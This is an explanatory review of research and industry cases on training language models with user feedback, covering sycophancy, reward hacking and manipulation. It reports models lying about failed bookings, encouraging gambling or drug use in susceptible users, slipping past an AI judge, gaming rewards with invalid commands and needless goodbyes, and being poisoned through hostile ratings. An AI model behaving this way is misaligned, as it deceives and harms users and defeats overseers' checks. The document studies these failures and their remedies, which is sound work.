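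In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons in which crowd workers preferred the selected reply minus the percentage in which they preferred BlenderBot's ordinary reply. The other columns give the percentage of replies that GPT-3.5 labeled as having each property.

| Signal used to pick the reply | Lead | Asks for information | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 32.5 | 17.0 | 9.0 |
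| User writes back at all | −1.0 | 47.5 | 24.5 | 12.5 |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 46.0 | 17.0 | 12.5 |
| User writes at least 5 words | +5.0 | 56.0 | 19.0 | 9.5 |
| At least 5 words, not negative | +8.5 | 60.0 | 13.0 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, positive | +6.5 | 41.0 | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| At least 5 words, joyful | +9.5 | 49.0 | 8.5 | 6.0 |

Choosing replies that the user was likely to answer brought no measurable gain in quality and produced the most controversial messages, possibly because people answer provocative messages. Signals that also required the user to be happy improved the replies and made them milder. The evidence for the improvement is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Each percentage for behaviour is based on 200 replies. The joy signal cut the number of controversial replies from 34 to 17, while the reply signal raised the number of unfriendly ones only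 from 18 to 25, which could be chance. Most of the leads are based on 200 comparisons, but those for writing back at all and for writing at least 5 words are based on only 100. The crowd workers' instructions also described a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which gave the joy signal a slight advantage.

The reply signal may have failed partly because it hardly distinguished one message from another. Its classifier gave ordinary replies an average score of 0.957 out of 1, so selection had little room to raise the score. Signals from later in the conversation were worse. Classifiers predicting how many more messages or words the user would send never reached 60% accuracy and were dropped.

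### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues changed the model itself and tried it with users of the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs because, of the three reactions they compared, hearts correlated most strongly with whether a new user was still active in the second week. That doesn't show that pleasing responses made people stay, since people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back.

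Han and colleagues first tested whether their classifier, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, could predict changes in the live heart rate. Meta had already run *A/B tests*, which assign users at random to different versions of a product and compare what they do, on ten earlier versions of the chatbot. The classifier's average score for each version on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the live heart rate. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to score well on the classifier, and a proxy that works on such models can fail once a model is trained to maximize it.

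They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. Training for all three used two reward models built from annotators' comparisons, with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Only the weight on hearts differed. Each version received at least a million prompts in the live test.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
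| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Heart classifier's average score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The classifier predicted the live results fairly well. Its scores rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than the live rates did, but within the live rates' 95% confidence intervals of 1–19% and 19–37%. Those intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent, although Meta randomised users rather than prompts and one user can leave many hearts. At one heart per thousand messages, the moderate version's gain is about 97 extra hearts in a million prompts, so it may not be real.

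Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. The loss was real but modest. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a score gap of 0.25 corresponds to a 56% chance that a person prefers the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's, and a gap of 0.07 to a 52% chance.

The rise of "bye" began in the training data. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In many of those conversations, the user had presumably already decided to leave, which led to both the farewell and the heart. The classifier couldn't distinguish this pattern from a preference for farewells, so it scored them higher. Training then sampled four responses to each prompt and reinforced the highest-scoring one,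 which favored responses that said goodbye whether or not the user was leaving. In one published example, a user typed gibberish several times and the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

But this habit can explain only a little of the 28% gain. An extra 2.1% of messages contained "bye", and if saying it doubled each message's chance of getting a heart, the overall rate would rise by about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from tone. The responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

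Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only in the aggressive version. The lower weight in the moderate version made the problem less noticeable but did not remove it. The moderate version still showed more than half of the aggressive version's increase in "bye", and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The helpfulness and safety rewards were the main restraint, along with a KL penalty. But each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't judge the responses that the heart classifier was choosing between. Han and colleagues suggest a stricter rule for future training, which would count the heart score only for responses that the helpfulness model already rates highly. Developers can block a shortcut in advance only if they have thought of it. Han and colleagues did this for length by checking that the classifier's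 scores hardly depended on it, and responses stayed within 2% of their original length.

### Fifteen versions of CharacterFlywheel

Another team at Meta gave user signals a much smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* describes the models behind the characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, and ran a week-long A/B test of each of the eight built after the public launch in July 2024. The tests measured *breadth*, roughly how regularly users engaged during the week, and *depth*, the total engagement of those who engaged at all.

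The main reward came from hired annotators, who compared pairs of responses and picked the more engaging one. The team also trained classifiers for five user signals: continuing the conversation, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. It used only the continuation and thumbs-up classifiers, and only to select training data. In a small study, these two had tended to agree with the annotators' reward model about which version was better.

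Several biases made the signals unsafe as rewards for reinforcement learning. Besides the biases described earlier, the team found that users tended to leave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and "have a good night" are common. The same pattern produced Meta's goodbyes in a different product, where users left a different reaction.

The team's clearest case of over-optimisation was version 12, released in November 2024. The table compares each version with its predecessor. The win rates are how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses, on prompts from real users and on prompts from Meta's internal testers.

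| Version | Win rate, users' prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
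| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on users' prompts and the worst result with actual users. The team concluded that training had pushed the policy into responses that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. It set a ceiling of 65% on the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, and reports that the later versions kept to it. The table doesn't support that rule very well, since versions 11 and 14 were also above 65% and were among the most successful. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, which the team also treats as a warning sign. Neither rule has much evidence behind it, because only one version clearly failed.

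The team said it restricted user signals to data selection because of this failure and the biases. But the reward model behind the high win rate was trained on annotators' comparisons, so the failure is weak evidence against user signals in particular.

In a smaller experiment, the team removed emojis from everything the reward model read so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Filtering the reward model's input is therefore not always enough, and the team began cleaning the training prompts as well.

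All the live results measure how much people used the characters. They leave open whether the extra use did those people any good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that it flattered them. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release.

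According to that account, the update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up in this way. As an invented example, suppose the primary reward favors a candid response over a flattering one by 0.4, and two new signals each favor the flattering one by 0.25. The candid response still scores 0.15 higher if only one signal is added, but the flattering one scores 0.10 higher if both are, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common. A developer who tests each change separately could miss this.

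OpenAI's A/B tests before release had a related weakness. They used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they partly measured what training had just increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidates on users. People preferred the responses of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could confirm or rule out this concern, and it released HH because of the user data.

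In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also won on daily return visits, so a longer-term signal would have to measure something other than whether people come back.

A/B tests can also mislead when a model changes what its users ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its average score by steering people towards easier requests. Suppose two models both satisfy users on 90% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones. If half of the first model's requests are easy, its satisfaction rate is 65%. If the second suggests simple follow-ups until 80% of its requests are easy, its rate reaches 80%, even though its answers are no better. OpenAI's accounts don't show that this happened with GPT-4o, but the thumbs-up and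 thumbs-down ratings and usage figures would not have ruled it out.

It is still unknown how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published the signal's weight or a comparison with the same update trained without the signal, like the baseline Han and colleagues used for hearts. OpenAI's two accounts also differ slightly. The shorter one describes thumbs as something OpenAI already used to shape its models, while the longer one calls the signal additional. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries were more definite and said the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked.

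There is also reason to doubt that the April change was the whole cause. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but its CEO, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included the March one. Some of the problem therefore came before the April update, whether from earlier training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or from something else.

### Accepted and rejected code

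In code completion, user signals reflect usefulness more closely. As a programmer types, the editor suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer either presses Tab to accept it or keeps typing. The programmer has a specific goal, can read the suggestion immediately, and has little reason to accept bad code out of politeness.

Cursor trains its completion model, Tab, directly on these decisions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

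$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of 0.15, so the model should show it. One with a 10% chance has an expected reward of −0.15, so the model should stay silent. The model learns this threshold without a separate classifier to predict acceptance, so this part of the training has no learned scorer. The reward used in practice also accounts for a suggestion's size and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

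The update is valid only for suggestions that the current policy made, so Cursor has to keep releasing new versions to collect fresh data. One round of release and data collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the improvement is almost entirely that the model interrupts programmers less.

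Training on acceptance may not have been necessary for this result. GitHub built a similar edit-suggestion feature for its Copilot assistant by fine-tuning a model on volunteers' recorded editing sessions. It later added reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the scorer, and it describes using acceptance rates to compare versions in A/B tests. Its May release showed 18.8% fewer suggestions at a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted again stayed about the same. To make the model suggest edits less often, GitHub added training examples in which the right choice was to suggest nothing, and adjusted the threshold for making a suggestion. The comparison is loose because the products and starting points differ, but GitHub reached much the same trade-off, apparently without using acceptance as a reward.

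Acceptance is also only a proxy for usefulness. GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate in Copilot. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that this can favor large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Completing a variable name, for example, is easy to get right but saves little work. GitHub therefore added other measures, including the number of accepted characters that remain in the code later. An early version trained with reinforcement learning also wrote overly long completions padded with comments, until GitHub penalized unnecessary comments.

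Cursor later extended its approach from single suggestions to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These changes are small, but both measures depend on what happened after users saw the work.

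Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes in its training. One arose because Cursor initially discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. On a task Composer was likely to fail, an ordinary attempt would probably earn a negative reward, while an invalid command earned zero, so training favored invalid commands on hard tasks. This zero was accidental, unlike the completion model's reward of zero for silence, which was deliberate and useful. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid commands as failures.

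The other loophole was asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the code Composer wrote, so the model could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall. Meta's heart-trained models, by contrast, had begun asking fewer questions. Both changes resulted from what the reward counted, and neither shows how many questions users wanted.

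Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in a live product, because real users object when the work is bad. That holds only if the reward reflects those objections. Cursor noticed the fall in edits by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and had to change the reward function by hand.

### Weight and restraint

| Case | Role of the user signal | Main restraint | Reported side effect |
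|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | Chose one reply out of 20 | The chatbot was never retrained | More controversial replies with one signal |
| Meta's hearts | Reward with a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, against 1.0 for the others combined | Helpfulness and safety rewards, KL penalty | Needless goodbyes, fewer questions |
| CharacterFlywheel | Extra score when choosing text to imitate | Annotators' preferences, limits on win rates | None traced to the signals after this restriction |
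| GPT-4o | Added reward of unpublished weight | Primary reward, expert testers | Flattery |
| Cursor's Tab | Basis of the reward | Penalty for rejected suggestions | None reported |
| Cursor's Composer | Source of the reward, with a part based on edits | Tests before each release, monitoring | Broken commands, needless questions |

Only Meta's heart experiment varied the weight given to the user signal and kept everything else the same. More weight led to more hearts, more goodbyes and less helpfulness. Across products, weight is a poor guide to the outcome. Tab's reward was based on whether users accepted its suggestions, with no reported problems, whereas GPT-4o had problems even though thumbs were only one of its several rewards.

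The difference probably comes from how easily a model can raise the signal without doing better work. A programmer who sees a wrong suggestion can reject it at once, which lowers the model's reward. A ChatGPT user who enjoys unearned praise has no such reason to object, and a thumbs-up for it counts as much as one for a correct answer. Tab can also avoid a bad reaction by staying silent, which earns a reward of zero, while a chatbot has to answer. These are companies' descriptions of their own products, though, and the table would not include a side effect that nobody looked for.

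Some developers have chosen not to train the policy on user signals at all. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes push notifications for videos. Clicks rise sharply when a notification mentions a celebrity or a specific number, and the developers feared that reinforcement learning would teach the model to invent such details. They tried DPO, PPO and GRPO but set them aside for the time being. Instead, a fine-tuned model writes candidates and a pairwise reward model selects among them. In a live test, the click rate still rose by 14% where the system's notifications replaced the existing ones.

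## Does training on user approval teach a model to manipulate users?

Meta's needless goodbyes and GPT-4o's flattery were crude ways of winning approval, and people noticed both. A more serious worry is that the same training could teach a model to *manipulate* users, meaning that it wins their approval by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some responses win a user's approval without helping the user.
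2. If those responses score higher than helpful ones, training finds them and makes them more common.
3. With enough training, the model therefore comes to rely on them.

Training on user approval might not teach a model to manipulate users. Approval might track real help so closely that manipulation rarely scores higher. The model might also never produce a manipulative response during training, or another reward might outweigh the approval that such a response receives.

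### When approval and help come apart

People slightly prefer responses that agree with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three datasets of human comparisons by how far they endorsed the user's view. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which used annotators in five countries. Some of this preference is harmless, because users are often right. But when a user made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live user feedback, so the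 small average preference is less reassuring for products that train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) asked about 400 people to discuss policy or revise emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, two were told to flatter to different degrees, and an "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pushing each version towards wrong answers. The objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed one 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet participants rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the uninstructed one, although with groups of about 50 people, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

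Ratings may also fail to penalise bad help. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices who used chatbots to solve problems gave a highly sycophantic one and a less sycophantic one equally high ratings for helpfulness and reliability. Those who noticed a difference attributed it to how they had written their prompts.

### What training amplifies

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a reward increases agreement with a user's false belief. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. Sort the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

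$$\frac{P^*(\text{agree})}{P^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{agree})}{P_{\text{ref}}(\text{correct})} \times \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}$$

Here $m$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses of each kind. Suppose the reference model agrees 20% of the time, every agreeing response scores 1.0, and every correction scores 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of $e^{1} \approx 2.7$, and the trained model agrees 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it agrees 97% of the time.

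Average rewards can mislead when optimisation is strong. Suppose corrections still score 0.5, but nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing responses now average only 0.3. With a very large penalty, $\beta = 10$, the policy changes little and agreement falls slightly. With $\beta = 0.5$, agreement rises to 79%, because the charming responses dominate the average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Light training can therefore look safe even when heavier training on the same reward is not.

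In tests where the user suggested a wrong answer, public reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average than disagreeing ones for 30–40% of questions. Best-of-n sampling made the model agree more often on those questions and less often on the others, so the same reward can encourage sycophancy with some users and honesty with others.

The formula also shows that training can't amplify a kind of response the reference model never writes. And some sycophancy exists before any training on approval, so finding it in a model doesn't prove that ratings caused it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from untuned to fully trained. Every untuned model already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and more so if the claim came from a professor. Untuned models rarely dropped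 a correct answer when the user objected, but this behavior appeared in all the later versions, including those that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning.

### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested the argument by training a model only on approval. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The top sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on both sets with KTO before the next round.

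| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or violence | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Apparent success, since the user can't see that the booking tool has failed | To lie that the booking worked, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after the user takes the risk | To leave out the drawbacks so that the user goes ahead |
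| Politics | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some advice conversations. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit considered taking medicine from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour. KTO explores only by random sampling, so a safety-trained policy must still have produced slightly worse replies often enough for training to build on them. RRHF with online sampling had led to empty pleasantries in a similar way.

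### Two per cent of users

Most people seeking help with an addiction would not reward a chatbot for encouraging it. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users who rated encouragement highly and users who preferred sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

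Training on user approval can teach a model to manipulate users even if only a few of them are susceptible. Suppose encouraging a harmful habit raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. A model that treats all users alike gets higher ratings from encouragement only if more than half of them are susceptible, but a model that can tell the two groups apart can encourage only the susceptible users and gain from each one. Hired annotators reduce this risk, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its response and can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share.

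In the main experiment, the model could easily identify susceptible users because it saw a profile of each user, and theirs described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Follow-up tests used weaker cues, and half of the users were susceptible. In one test, the model learned to target people whose profiles suggested that they liked red instead of blue. In another, users had no profiles and both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to judge from their next message. It made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. These tests show that a model can use an arbitrary cue, but they do not show that it could use such weak cues to pick out susceptible users if they were only 2% of all users.

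Standard tests missed most of this. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed after training, and when 2% of users were susceptible, they did not differ from the original model's. When the researchers asked a trained model to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### How much the simulation can show

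Williams and colleagues acknowledge that two features of the settings are unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions reliably led to good experiences. The users were also language models following prompts. The reply is that the results require only a small minority of real people to rate responses as these simulated users did. Some users want validation, some judge a response before they see its consequences, and nobody can see a hidden tool error.

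That answers the objection that most people are sensible, but it leaves open how strong the effect would be in a product. First, the experiment used no other reward, whereas Meta's heart-trained models were also trained on scores from helpfulness and safety models. Second, if the experiment selected examples from all conversations together, as the published algorithm does, susceptible users could have supplied up to 32% of the positive examples ($2/6.25$) while making up 2% of the population. In a live product, they would have that much influence only if they left reactions far more often than other users.

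Williams and colleagues cite a separate study with real people, in which training on evaluators' feedback led models to convince people of wrong answers. They also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging dangerous acts happened on some of the few platforms known to optimise for user feedback. This overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't establish that the training was responsible.

### Newer models and human buyers

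In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 different people, chose between two versions of each text, and the models were trained on the versions it chose.

Harmful content mostly increased after training. The largest relative rise was in disinformation in Qwen's posts, which grew 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. In Llama's posts, disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. More deception did not always bring many more sales. With the simpler of two training methods, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but the model won hardly any more customers.

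Human buyers preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The share of misleading descriptions rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so deception can explain very little of that lead. The trained model seems to have become more persuasive mainly by honest means.

Current models can also exploit a person's weakness without special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then instructed the model, without the customer's knowledge, to promote the other one. Fourteen models complied, and 12 used the customer's distress or money trouble as an argument. One told an airline passenger that because money was tight, a $150 voucher was a better choice than a $420 refund. The exception was GPT-6.1-sol, which pushed the hidden goal in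 at most 2.1% of replies. The models were following an instruction rather than seeking a reward, but the experiment shows that most of these models already have the skill that training on approval could draw out.

Many products also store the information a model would need to manipulate users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models.

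### Ratings as an attack

Users can also manipulate the model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated attackers who could only write prompts and rate the responses. They mixed the attackers' ratings with ordinary feedback and used KTO to train Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the combined data. When 200 of the 2,000 examples came from attackers, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 65% of the time, up from 5%. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

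A few hostile users may influence a model even when honest users far outnumber them. In a test with false financial news, 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate at which the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%. The number of hostile ratings mattered more than their share. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary ratings concern other subjects and so don't counteract the attack.

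The multiple-choice format overstates the danger for facts. When the model answered in its own words, it mostly kept to what it already knew, repeating the false claim in only 16% of answers even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile. Code was more vulnerable, and 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw that the attackers had favoured. It may be easier to reinforce a bad habit a model already has than to teach it a new falsehood. DPO on the same data had a much weaker effect, at 11% in the multiple-choice test and 5% in open answers.

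These experiments assume that every hostile rating reaches the training set. A company that trains on a small sample of its traffic would reduce the number of hostile ratings as well as their share. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* pipeline, for example, avoids redundancy by discarding prompts that closely resemble others. This might also remove repeated attacks, but the team did not test this.

### Safety data and AI judges

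Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix examples from public safety datasets into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a developer relying on them would have thought the model safer than it was. The safety examples probably taught good behaviour on prompts like their own, while the approval signal still rewarded harmful behaviour towards susceptible users.

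They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by raising doubts about the destination's weather. The judge missed this subtler tactic, even though it had access to the tool errors and its instructions described hiding an error as deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

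The later experiment by Jiang and colleagues gives more reason for caution. AI judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy at telling an exploitative sales push from an ordinary one, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

Using a judge's verdict as the reward can also add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against scoring rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that downplayed those values. The researchers had picked the values most likely to cause this problem, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

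### Ratings after the outcome

A response can more easily change what a user expects to happen than what actually happens. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore collects the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so a language model simulates the user's decision and its result, and a simulated user compares two conversations after seeing that result. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the policy can't improve its score by making the user too optimistic.

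Researchers used DPO to train two versions of Llama-3-8B as a shopping assistant, one on ratings given before the outcome and one on ratings given after it, and then tested both on 200 people. Each person needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which products had it. Utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid.

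| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People's rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returned purchases) | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were equally popular until people learned what they had bought, so an A/B test on immediate ratings would have found no difference between them. This result is the best evidence for any of the remedies because real people made the final judgements. But shopping for one feature is an easy case, since the outcome arrives quickly and is either right or wrong. Predicting the effects of a month of bad advice about drinking would be much harder for a simulator.

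Later satisfaction is also a proxy. In the risky-advice setting of Williams and colleagues, users rated the advice after taking the risk, and they gave harmful advice high ratings because the experience had been pleasant. Delaying the rating helps only if the harm becomes apparent before the user gives it.

### Limits on agreement and counts of habits

Developers usually combine rewards in a weighted sum, which allows a large gain in approval to make up for a loss of honesty. A constraint instead sets a limit that no amount of approval can buy off. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps the policy from agreeing with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. It subtracts a penalty from agreeing responses:

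$$\lambda(x) = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_{\text{agree}}}{m_{\text{correct}}}\right)$$

In the earlier example with rewards of 1.0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and agreement stays at 20%. With $\beta = 0.5$, a fixed penalty of 0.3 would let agreement rise to 27%. In the example with a few charming responses, the penalty is 1.36 even though agreeing responses score lower on average. Computing a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts that holds the average rate of agreement steady. This has the same form as a weighted sum, but the limit on agreement determines the weight.

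The derivation is exact, but Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty. The penalty requires a detector that recognises agreement and knows when the user is wrong, and a policy trained with it could learn forms of agreement that the detector misses, much as the booking model evaded its judge. The limit also preserves any sycophancy the reference model already has. Han and colleagues propose another constraint, counting hearts only for responses that already score well on helpfulness, but no test of it has been published.

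An easier precaution is to track stylistic habits that could win approval by themselves. Before training its main reward model, the *CharacterFlywheel* team removes pairs of responses that differ too much in length or number of emojis, and its annotators flag phrases that recur across conversations. Counting words would also have exposed Meta's "bye" habit early. But the team does not report the separate effect of each check, and no particular word would show that a model had talked someone out of a booking.

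Overall rates can also hide that a model is targeting a small group of users. If a model encourages gambling in every conversation with 2% of its users and never with the others, the overall rate is 2%, and a benchmark that lacks those users' cues will miss the behaviour. To find it, a developer would have to compare groups of users and read conversations from each.
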